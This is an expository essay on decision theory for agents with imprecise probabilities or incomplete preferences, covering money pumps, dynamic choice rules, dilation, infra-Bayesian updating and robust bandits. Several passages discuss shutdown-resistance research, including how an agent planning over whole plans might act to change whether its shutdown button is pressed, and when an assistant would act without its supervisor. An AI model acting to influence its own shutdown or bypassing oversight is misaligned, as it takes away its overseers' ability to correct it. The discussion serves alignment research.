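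Elga considers rules that would prevent this and rejects each one. The agent could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of its interval, but then a single number would serve just as well. It could discard the probabilities that don't fit its first choice, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the patch, just as putting on a raincoat gives the wearer no evidence of rain. Or the agent could refuse the bet against the patch while planning to accept the bet on it.

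In his objection to planning, Elga says a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He gives the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case, she has just refused one bet and must decide whether to take a second. In another case, she hears only about the second bet. The sums at stake in that bet are the same in both cases, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require her to accept it in one and permit her to refuse it in the other.

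Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Most of Elga's critics instead look for a rule under which the agent accepts at least one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about choices over time and that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Maxmin, for example, requires the patch agent to accept both bets if it looks ahead. Once it has accepted the bet against the patch, accepting the other gives a sure 1, while refusing leaves it with a lowest expected utility of −5. If it has refused the bet against the patch, it will refuse the other too, since that bet's lowest expected utility is −4. So at the start it chooses between a sure 1 and 0. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also replies in this way.

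Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, notes that an agent whose rule permits several choices cannot give this reply, because it cannot work out which bets it will accept later. She argues that the reply also fails for maxmin and similar rules, since an agent with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways. This instability seems less of a problem for a program whose designer has fixed both the credal set and the rule, because the program can compute its next choice.

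Maxmin agents are also vulnerable to a different money pump, Gustafsson's pump against preferences like those Ellsberg found. In one example, a maxmin agent whose utility is proportional to money holds a ticket on a draw from Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls. The ticket becomes a bet on red or yellow if a fair coin lands heads, and a bet on black if it lands tails. Each bet pays $100. After the toss, the agent can pay $2 to swap its bet for one on black or yellow if the coin landed heads, or for one on red if it landed tails. The agent will pay either way, because the swap raises its lowest chance of winning by 1/3. But before the toss, the ticket gives it an even chance of winning whatever colour is drawn, with or without the swap. The agent can foresee that it will waste $2, so it will pay $1 now to prevent the later offer. Maxmin preferences are complete, so completing an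 agent's preferences does not by itself protect it from paying for nothing.

Thornley's approach works for Elga's bets too. An agent that has refused the bet against the patch can remember that it could have had a sure gain of 1 by accepting both bets. Refusing again would leave it with 0, so it accepts the bet on the patch. As Elga says, Sally faces the same sums of money in both of her cases. But she has no preference about the second bet in either case, so by keeping to a plan she loses nothing she cares about and avoids missing a sure gain.

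### Closing gaps in advance

An agent with gaps in its preferences might also do badly when nobody is trying to exploit it. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such an agent has a reason to commit in advance to choices that complete its preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they accept a swap only if both prefer it, so the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

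Suppose the pair start with mushroom 40 times and are offered anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. They start with anchovy 80 times and are offered pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. They end up with 40 mushroom pizzas and 80 anchovy. If they instead sign a contract under which Wentworth gives up his veto and Lorell tosses a coin each time to decide whether to veto, they end up on average with 80 anchovy pizzas, as before, and 40 pepperoni instead of 40 mushroom, a result both prefer.

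Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They expect such agents to make these commitments until their preferences fit a single utility function.

Thornley replied that the contract helps only because the pair uses a short-sighted rule, under which it considers one swap at a time. Thornley's alternative has the agent compare whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. (Brian Weatherson had defended a similar principle, called Caprice, for credal sets.) If the pair knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will not stay with mushroom, and it still doesn't have to rank anchovy. If it doesn't know about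 the later swap, it won't realise it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell noticed that their pair ignores the future when it trades but not when it signs the contract. They suggested that a designer, or a training process, could look ahead on the pair's behalf. Thornley accepts this is possible but points out that the designer would need to know which trades are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two equally likely situations. In one it does badly by choosing A, and in the other by choosing B. Whatever preference between A and B the designer gives it, the agent has an even chance of doing badly.

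Wentworth also objected that a real agent may look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Suppose the patch agent can give up its booking to apply the patch, and there is then an even chance that someone will offer it a booking worth 0.5 more than the original. If it would accept that offer, its expected gain from giving up the booking rather than keeping it is 6.5p − 3.75, which ranges from −1.15 to 1.45 depending on p. The agent may therefore keep the original booking, and if the better offer would have come, it will do worse than it could have.

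One commenter thought this showed that keeping the booking was a mistake, because giving it up leads to something better if the offer comes and to something no worse if it does not. Thornley answered that an agent that always chose this way would have cyclic preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles show. The agent took a risk that was worth taking under some of the probabilities in its set, which is different from accepting a sure loss.

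### Choosing among whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves several theorems about a rule of this kind. The rule builds on *strong maximality*, which Richard Bradley proposed for single choices. The agent removes every option that is worse than another available one, then removes any option it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. If its preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing, so the rule is ordinary maximality. The step matters for agents that meet only the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference.

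Petersen's *dynamic strong maximality* applies this test to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach. At each point, the agent finds the plans still available that pass the test, then drops any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Dropping plans this way only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against its preferences. In Gustafsson's series of four offers, all the plans that involve a fee fail the test at the start. The agent will either refuse every offer and ask, or apply the patch at offer 3, and it pays nothing in either case.

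Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Without uncertainty, an agent that uses strong maximality is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. An agent that plans with the dynamic rule is also opportunistic. This result holds under uncertainty too, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its predicted later choices is opportunistic without that condition, but it still needs the dynamic rule, because strong maximality alone may let it miss a sure gain.

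The proofs assume a finite number of choice points and preferences that do not change. They also assume the agent has a single probability function, so they cover conflicting values but not the patch agent's credal set. The rule still gives a sensible answer for Elga's bets. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both, so the agent rules out refusing both and may follow any of the other three plans.

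The guarantees change if the agent discovers options it had not considered. It may find that it has already passed up something better, but this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences. Petersen's theorems also don't refute Gustafsson's premise. They show that an agent can avoid sure losses by using its past choices to break ties, but Gustafsson objects to using past choices at all.

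### Whether the gaps survive

Even if an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences, it might end up behaving as if it had completed them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they do not resist shutdown. This proposal could fail if an agent's efforts to avoid losses made it care when it was shut down.

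An unexpected offer can make an agent act as if it had a preference it lacks. Suppose the patch agent turns down a booking worth 0.5 more than the original and chooses to apply the patch. Someone then unexpectedly offers it the original booking instead. The agent could not rank that booking against applying the patch, but it must now refuse, because the booking is worse than the one it turned down. An observer would see an agent that seemed to prefer applying the patch.

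Petersen calls this *trammelling* and proves a limit on it. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes, and it can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. If its preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, then even as new options appear, it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. Thornley's proposal has this structure if the agent can compare any two courses of events of the same length. Petersen's limit does not cover the patch agent, because its options do not fall into such classes. It can compare asking with asking for a fee of 3, and asking for a fee of 3 with applying, which is better at every p, but it cannot compare asking with applying.

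When the agent knows all its options in advance, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs. They compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the direction arbitrarily.

Wentworth thinks this only moves the trammelling to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. It might pick a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then work to make sure the plan succeeds. If so, a designer gains little from knowing that the agent would have been equally willing to follow a different plan. Another critic added that foresight can make an agent reliably choose one of two options it cannot rank. Suppose it cannot rank A against B, and it can either take A,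 or take B and later swap it for an improved A. It will always take B first. If A and B differ in whether someone has pressed the button, the agent will sometimes act to change whether the button is pressed.

Petersen replies that the agent's choices across separate occasions do not fit a complete ranking. When offered A, B and an improved A, it may take B on one occasion and the improved A on another. Indifference between B and the improved A would not explain this, because an indifferent agent would always take an improved B over the improved A, and this agent may not.

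A single run of choices cannot show whether an agent's preferences are incomplete. Thornley gives the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses an improved B. No complete ranking would allow this if the agent judged each swap separately, because the first two swaps would show indifference between A and B, and the improvement would break the tie. But an agent that ranked A highest and foresaw all three offers could make the same choices, since it would lose nothing by holding B temporarily.

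Many fresh runs of the same program are more informative. If the program sometimes asks and sometimes applies the patch, and a small improvement to asking does not make it ask every time, then no single complete ranking explains its choices across runs. The program might still pick a complete ranking at random at the start of each run and follow it throughout, which is close to what Wentworth suspects.

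To test for that, we could let the agent give up some value to protect its plan. Suppose it has decided to apply the patch and then learns that a fault has an even chance of making it ask instead, unless it gives up 0.1. An agent that has settled on p = 0.8 expects to lose 1.2 from the fault, so it will give up the 0.1. An agent that still takes p = 0.4 seriously may refuse, because at that probability it would gain 1.4 on average from the fault. It may still refuse if applying becomes slightly more valuable. But dynamic strong maximality also permits it to give up the 0.1, so the rule alone does not guarantee that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Petersen agrees, and notes that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for this purpose.

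## Whether evidence helps an agent that holds a set of probabilities

After three cases, the patch agent could not rank applying the patch against asking a person. Once it has seen 30 cases, 20 of them compatible, its range of probabilities has narrowed to between 0.625 and 0.6875, and it prefers applying the patch at every probability in that range.

To get there, the agent updated each probability function in its set separately, using the ordinary formula for conditional probability. This rule is *generalised conditioning*. If C is the old set and E is the evidence, the new probabilities for a hypothesis H are

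{ P(H | E) : P in C and P(E) > 0 }.

The 30 cases brought the functions close together because each function's starting estimate carried only as much weight as two observations. Evidence can also leave a range of probabilities as wide as it was, or even widen it.

### Starting from every possible prior

An agent that wanted to assume nothing about patches might include priors of every weight, instead of fixing Walley's s at 2. After 20 successes in 30 cases, a prior with initial estimate t and weight s gives a probability of (20 + st)/(30 + s). With s = 3,000, this is about 0.017 if t is 0.01 and about 0.987 if t is 0.99. Heavier priors can give probabilities even closer to 0 and 1, so the agent's range covers everything in between. More data will not narrow this range, because the set always contains priors heavy enough to outweigh the data.

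*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses this problem under the name *belief inertia*. The problem also arises if every function in the set assigns probability 1 to a particular value for the long-run share of compatible patches. If one function does this for 0.3 and another for 0.9, their probabilities that the next patch is compatible stay at 0.3 and 0.9, whatever the record.

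Walley avoids inertia by limiting how much weight a prior can have. Another remedy is to discard the probability functions that predicted the data badly. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* proposes a model in which the agent updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test of this kind. In earlier models by Massimo Marinacci and by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, ambiguity vanishes as data accumulate and the agent learns the truth. The newer model allows some ambiguity to remain, to fit experiments in which people kept violating Savage's sure-thing principle.

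A simple test would keep only those shares that make the record at least a tenth as likely as the best-fitting share does. After 20 successes in 30 cases, this leaves shares from about 0.47 to 0.83. The agent has learned something, but it still cannot rank applying against asking, because the two tie at 8/13, or about 0.615, which is inside that range. A stricter cutoff would let it rank them after fewer cases. The designer therefore has to choose a cutoff instead of s. Either choice determines how fast the agent learns, and an agent that starts with no restriction learns nothing.

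### Two coins

Someone tosses two coins. One is fair. The other may be biased, and the agent knows only that its chance of heads, q, is between 0.1 and 0.9. The tosses are independent. The agent will not see either coin, but someone will tell it whether they match.

Before the news, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 0.5 for every q. The probability of a match is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is also 0.5. The formula for conditional probability then gives

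P(heads | match) = 0.5q / 0.5 = q

P(heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − q) / 0.5 = 1 − q.

Whether or not the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent had an exact probability and knew in advance that either answer would replace it with this wide range, an effect called *dilation*.

Suppose the agent can also bet on the fair coin, gaining 1 if it landed heads and losing 0.8 if it landed tails. Before the news, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. After either answer, its lowest expected value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62. A maxmin agent, which judges acts by their lowest expected utility, will accept the bet before the news and refuse it afterwards. If it foresees this, it will pay anything up to 0.1 not to be told.

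The example also works with a narrower range. We could replace the biased coin with the patch, whose probability of compatibility was between 0.4 and 0.8 after three cases, and count heads with "compatible" or tails with "incompatible" as a match. The probability of heads would then range from 0.4 to 0.8 after a match and from 0.2 to 0.6 after a mismatch. The maxmin agent would again refuse the bet in either case.

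Dilation happens here because the news links the fair coin, whose probability of heads the agent knew, to an event whose probability q it did not know. A match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads if q is 0.9, and that it landed tails if q is 0.1. The agent takes both values of q seriously, so it has strong evidence but cannot tell whether it favors heads or tails.

In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision. They had earlier worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some statistical models dilation still occurs as the sample grows without limit.

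Changing the updating rule does not reliably prevent dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that the same set of probabilities can dilate under one rule and not under another, and that choosing a rule involves an assumption about why the rest of the information is missing. Some rules have the opposite fault, *contraction*, in which the range narrows whatever the agent learns. One natural alternative is to keep only the values of q that gave the news the highest probability. This makes no difference in the coin example, because every value of q gave the news a probability of one half.

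### The value of free information

The maxmin agent's wish not to know conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent with one probability function can choose an act now, or first learn which of the events E₁, E₂, … is true and then choose from the same acts. Good proved that learning first never has the lower expected utility:

Σ P(E_k) · max_A E[u(A) | E_k] ≥ max_A Σ P(E_k) · E[u(A) | E_k].

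Both sums run over the possible answers, and max_A means choosing the best act A. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each answer, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. An agent that learns first can always choose the same act whatever the answer, so it cannot do worse.

After three cases, a Bayesian version of the patch agent with a uniform prior and p = 0.6 would ask, which is worth 2.2. If it could first learn how one more comparable patch turned out, its choice would depend on the result. If that patch was compatible, p rises to 2/3 and applying is best, at about 3.33. If it was incompatible, p falls to 0.5 and asking is best, at 1.5. The expected value with the extra case is 0.6 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.6, so the extra case is worth 0.4.

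The theorem assumes that the information is free in Good's sense, meaning that learning it changes neither the available acts nor the value of their outcomes. The news about the coins is free in this sense. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example of information that isn't. Someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* is offered the name of the murderer, which would spoil the book.

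Good's theorem applies to each probability function in the agent's set, so a Bayesian who is sure of any particular value of q would not expect to be harmed by learning whether the coins match. A Bayesian who was sure that q was 0.9 would bet only if the coins matched, and one who was sure that q was 0.1 would bet only if they did not. Each would expect to gain 0.41.

Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the agent to a committee. Each member would welcome the news if they could decide alone what to do next. But the committee will decide together, and under maxmin it will refuse the bet whatever the news is. All the members can foresee this, so they agree that the committee is better off not knowing.

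### When avoiding evidence is optional

Bradley and Steele begin with three claims that cannot all be true: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it is rational to have imprecise beliefs, and every plausible rule for acting on imprecise beliefs sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They suggest weakening the first claim, arguing that a good rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it. Maxmin fails this test. Maximality passes it, because it permits any act unless some other act has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

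An agent using maximality often cannot predict its own later choices. After hearing about the coins, it may either bet or refuse. Bradley and Steele's proof therefore gives learning several possible values at each probability. If q is 0.9, betting after a match contributes 0.41 to the expected value and betting after a mismatch contributes −0.31. The agent may bet in both cases, only after a match, only after a mismatch, or in neither case, so learning could be worth 0.1, 0.41, −0.31 or 0. Bradley and Steele count not learning as better only if, at every probability in the set, its lowest possible value is above the highest possible value of learning. Here not learning is worth 0.1, which is below 0.41, so it does not count as better.

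The same reasoning works in general. Whatever the answer is, maximality permits the act that a given probability function in the agent's set ranks highest. One possible value of learning is therefore the value a Bayesian with that function would expect from it. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning.

This result is modest, because the agent may still pay 0.05 to avoid the news when learning could turn out to be worth −0.31. Bradley and Steele reply that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. Suppose an agent follows a rule that ranks every pair of acts but violates independence, so that the agent prefers A to B but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. If the agent learns that the gamble has not yielded C before it chooses, it will choose A over B, so learning first leaves it with the gamble it likes less. The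 agent will therefore pay to choose before it learns.

A designer could add a rule requiring the agent to gather free evidence whenever it can. That removes the payment, but the agent might still use the evidence badly, for example by betting only after a mismatch when q is actually 0.9.

An agent that chooses among whole plans does better. Hearing the news and betting anyway is worth 0.1 at every q, while paying 0.05 to bet without the news is worth only 0.05 at every q, so the unanimity rule excludes paying. Bradley and Steele say that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it, but they don't let their agent choose whole plans. In their account, an agent should treat its later self as someone whose choices it can predict but not control, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the sirens.

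### Sets that keep plans consistent

The problem also disappears if the agent starts with a different set of probabilities. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) ask when a maxmin agent's plans stay consistent over time. Their condition is that if two acts yield the same until some news arrives, and one will be at least as good as the other whatever the news is, then it must also be at least as good beforehand. They prove that maxmin preferences meet this condition exactly when the agent uses generalised conditioning and its set is *rectangular*.

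A set of probability functions is rectangular if it contains every function that we can build from its members as follows. We take the probabilities that one member gives to the possible answers. For each answer, we then take the probabilities conditional on that answer from any member, and we can use different members for different answers. Finally, we combine these into a single probability function.

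The set for the two coins is not rectangular. One function in it gives heads a probability of 0.1 after a match, and another does so after a mismatch. A match and a mismatch each have a probability of one half, so combining the two functions produces one that gives heads a probability of 0.1 before any news. If we add all such combinations, the agent's initial range for the fair coin becomes 0.1 to 0.9. The agent then refuses the bet from the start and has no reason to avoid the news, but it has become consistent only by giving up its knowledge that the coin is fair.

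Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback. They work through a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, where the agent thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue. It will learn whether the ball is green before it learns the exact colour. At first, a bet on blue or green wins with a probability of 2/3 and a bet on red or green with a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent bets on blue or green, as Ellsberg found people commonly do. To make the agent consistent, we replace its set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which lets the probability of red vary from 1/5 to 5/9, although the agent knows it is 1/3. The lowest probability of winning is now 4/9 for the bet on blue or green and still 1/2 for the bet on red or green, so the agent reverses the preference that maxmin was supposed to explain.

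They conclude that consistency is a problem in some settings but natural in others. For example, an agent might watch a quantity that goes up or down by one each day and think that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever happened on earlier days. An agent that forms its beliefs one step at a time like this automatically has a rectangular set of probabilities.

Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the agent in the urn example instead learned first whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. A program's designer would need to know the order of the program's future observations before choosing its set, which is difficult if the program will work in unfamiliar conditions.

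### Counting what might have happened

*Infra-Bayesianism* keeps the original set and changes the updating rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing this theory in 2020 as part of a research programme on AI alignment. An infra-Bayesian agent follows maxmin, but when it learns that an event did not happen, it keeps a record of the value it would have expected if the event had happened.

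Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update for a finite number of outcomes. Each member of the agent's set consists of a probability function μ, a scale λ and a number b, called the offset. It gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent judges f by the lowest such value in its set. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent learns E, it restricts λμ to the outcomes in E and adds to b the expected payoff from the outcomes outside E:

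(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to E, b + λ · E_μ[payoff outside E]).

It then rescales all the values in the same way, which does not change their order.

Before the news about the coins, the best plan for a maxmin agent is to bet whatever the answer, since this is worth 0.1 at every q. Suppose it adopts this plan and then hears that the coins match. Had they not matched, it would also have bet, and the expected payoff from that possibility goes into the offset:

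| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from "no match" | 0.41 | −0.31 | |
| Bet now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refuse now | 0.41 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

Generalised conditioning discards the offsets, which makes the bet look dangerous. An agent that keeps the offsets can see that a loss in one case would have come with a gain in the other. Betting then has the higher minimum, so the agent sticks to its plan.

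This agent never has a reason to pay to avoid free evidence. One of its plans is to ignore the evidence, so its best plan with the evidence is at least as good as its best plan without it. If its set contains only one probability function, the offset adds the same amount to every act, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

One drawback of the update is that its result depends on the agent's payoffs and plans as well as on the evidence, so a designer can't update the agent's beliefs first and decide what it should want later. For example, if the agent had planned to refuse the bet after a mismatch, the offsets would be zero and it would refuse after a match too. The update also violates Hammond's premise that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. A critic could ask why an agent that knows the coins match should care what it would have won if they had not. The reply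 is that the agent carries out the plan it judged best because it cares about this.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Their update turns straight lines into straight lines, so the agent needs to store only the corner points of its set. In a test with ambiguity, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The tests cover small problems in which the agent's actions don't affect its later situation, so they provide little evidence about how the method would handle harder problems.

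### Learning when no hypothesis is exact

An agent can update consistently and still never learn to act well. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that this assumption is especially doubtful when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if both players use strategies outside the class, both assumptions are false.

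*Robust bandits* need a weaker assumption. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several "arms" and gets a reward that depends on chance. It has to try the arms to find out which is best. In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis h assigns every arm x a credal set h(x) instead of a single probability distribution. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner does not know which. In each round:

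1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), perhaps in response to what has happened so far.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees y and gets the reward r(x, y).

The guaranteed value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

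R_T = T · V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Regret compares the learner with someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start but not what the adversary would do. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

The patch agent handles a long series of patches and considers two hypotheses. Under the loose hypothesis, the probability that each patch is compatible is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the best payoff the agent can guarantee is 0.8 per patch, by asking. Under the tight hypothesis, the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the best guarantee is 4 per patch, by applying. The agent can start by applying patches. If at least 70 per cent of them are compatible, it earns at least 4 per patch on average, which meets the best guarantee under either hypothesis. If the share falls well below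 70 per cent, the agent can reject the tight hypothesis and start asking.

The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true. If the loose hypothesis is true but the adversary always chooses a probability of 0.75, the results will look the same as under the tight one. This does no harm, since the agent is earning far more than the 0.8 it would have to match.

The agent is also optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though it judges each act by the worst case within a hypothesis. If it applied maxmin to both hypotheses at once, it would ask every time. It would then earn as little as 2.9 per patch if the tight hypothesis were true, and its regret could grow by 1.1 with every patch.

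*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this framework and showed that it amounts to a game between the learner and an adversary, with V* as the game's value. It gives a learning algorithm for a family of problems whose hypotheses are roughly linear in form, and limits on how well any algorithm could do in certain cases. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a much wider class of problems, including some in which the agent's actions change its later situation. It characterised the problems in which regret can be kept from growing faster than some power of T below 1, and improved the best known bounds for two kinds of problem. It did not address how much computation the learner would need.

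### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak study computation for a linear version of the problem. Each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome a point in another, possibly in many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The adversary may choose any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies these equations. A condition rules out hypotheses whose solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes.

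The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that summarises the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It treats the combinations inside the ellipsoid as the only possible ones, and picks the arm whose worst possible outcome is best. This is optimistic, because the adversary may have worse outcomes available that it has not used yet. If an arm's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. As long as the averages stay inside, the learner earns close to V*.

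In the simplest version, the learner plays the same arm for a block of n rounds before checking the average. A block that leads to an enlargement can cost up to about n in regret. Any other block costs about √n, because an average of n noisy outcomes is off by about 1/√n. There are about T/n blocks, so the total is roughly

n · log n + T/√n.

Blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds keep this lowest, and regret then grows like T^(2/3).

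The better version checks the average after every round. It also penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid according to how far outside they are, instead of treating them as impossible. The learner can then abandon a bad arm after a few surprising outcomes, without waiting for the end of the block. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret bound grows like √T instead of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring those factors and constants, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

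No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of this problem and every algorithm for them has worst-case regret of at least order √T.

The learner also runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds and the size of the problem. The hardest step is choosing the arm, because the learner must find the maximum of a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality, a standard technique, to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single maximisation problem that a known algorithm can solve quickly to high accuracy.

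Small changes to the problem make it *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

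The simplex case is a significant limitation because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. With only two outcomes, such as compatible and incompatible, the simplex is a line segment, which is also a one-dimensional ball. But an agent that has to distinguish many outcomes may face the hard version.

### A low benchmark

The guarantee is only as good as V*. Suppose the loose hypothesis about patches is true, so V* is 0.8, but the adversary is harmless and two thirds of patches are always compatible. An agent that always asks earns about 2.67 per patch. Over 1,000 patches its regret is about −1,870, which is very good by this measure, but it would have earned about 670 more by applying every patch. Kosoy and Pathak note that their benchmark is easier to reach than the best hypothesis in hindsight, the benchmark usually used in some related work.

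A designer can raise the benchmark by including tighter hypotheses, as in the two-hypothesis example. But at least one hypothesis has to be true, meaning that the adversary always stays within that hypothesis's credal sets. A hypothesis that permits everything is always true but guarantees almost nothing, so the designer needs to know something about the environment for the guarantee to be useful.

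The bound also concerns total reward over many rounds, so it isn't useful for an agent that has seen three cases and must decide about one patch. It doesn't prevent a disastrous early experiment either, because in a bandit problem each round starts afresh and later rewards can make up for any loss. An agent that can permanently damage the system it runs on has no guarantee that it can recover.

Finally, the learner knows the reward function from the start and is uncertain only about what will happen, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning what people want.

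## Whether agents can learn and keep incomplete preferences

An assistant usually has to learn what a person wants from her choices, and if her preferences are incomplete, it has to learn where the gaps are as well. Some researchers also want to give agents incomplete preferences so that the agents will not try to influence the timing of their own shutdown.

### When an assistant should defer

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors described a game in which an assistant can carry out a new act, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then either allows the act or switches the assistant off. The assistant aims only to do what is best for her, but it has to infer her utilities from her behaviour. Researchers call this an *assistance game*. Benavoli and colleagues analyse it as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other does not and sends a message about it. Here the person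 knows her own utility function, and her recorded choices are the message.

Let D be the amount by which the new act is better for her than the status quo. The assistant gets D if it acts and 0 if it does nothing. If it defers, it gets D when she allows the act and 0 when she stops it. She may misjudge the act, so suppose that, as in the standard model of noisy choice, she allows it with probability Φ(D/τ), where a larger τ means more mistakes. The value of deferring is then

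E[D · Φ(D/τ)].

An assistant that is sure of D has nothing to learn from her decision, and deferring only adds the risk that she will get it wrong, so it never defers unless D is exactly zero. If she never makes mistakes, an unsure assistant loses nothing by deferring, because she will allow the act exactly when it is good for her.

Suppose the patch agent's best estimate is that installing a certain patch is worth 1 more to her than leaving it alone. Its uncertainty about D follows a normal distribution, with the standard deviation in the first column:

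| Uncertainty about D | Her errors (τ) | Act now | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove, for two models of human error, that an assistant will stay under a fallible person's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. This uncertainty is not always enough, because an assistant that thinks her judgment is poor will act without her, as the last row shows. A neural network that outputs a single estimate of each act's utility does not represent this uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues instead use Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over utility functions. They also show, for variants of the game, that the person has no incentive to misreport her preferences.

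### People who cannot choose

A person with gaps in her preferences can look like the person in the last row even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she has to pick one of two incomparable options, she will seem prone to error, because she may reverse her choice the next time. An assistant that uses one value of τ for all her choices will explain her reversals by raising τ, and will then defer to her less, even on questions where her preferences are clear.

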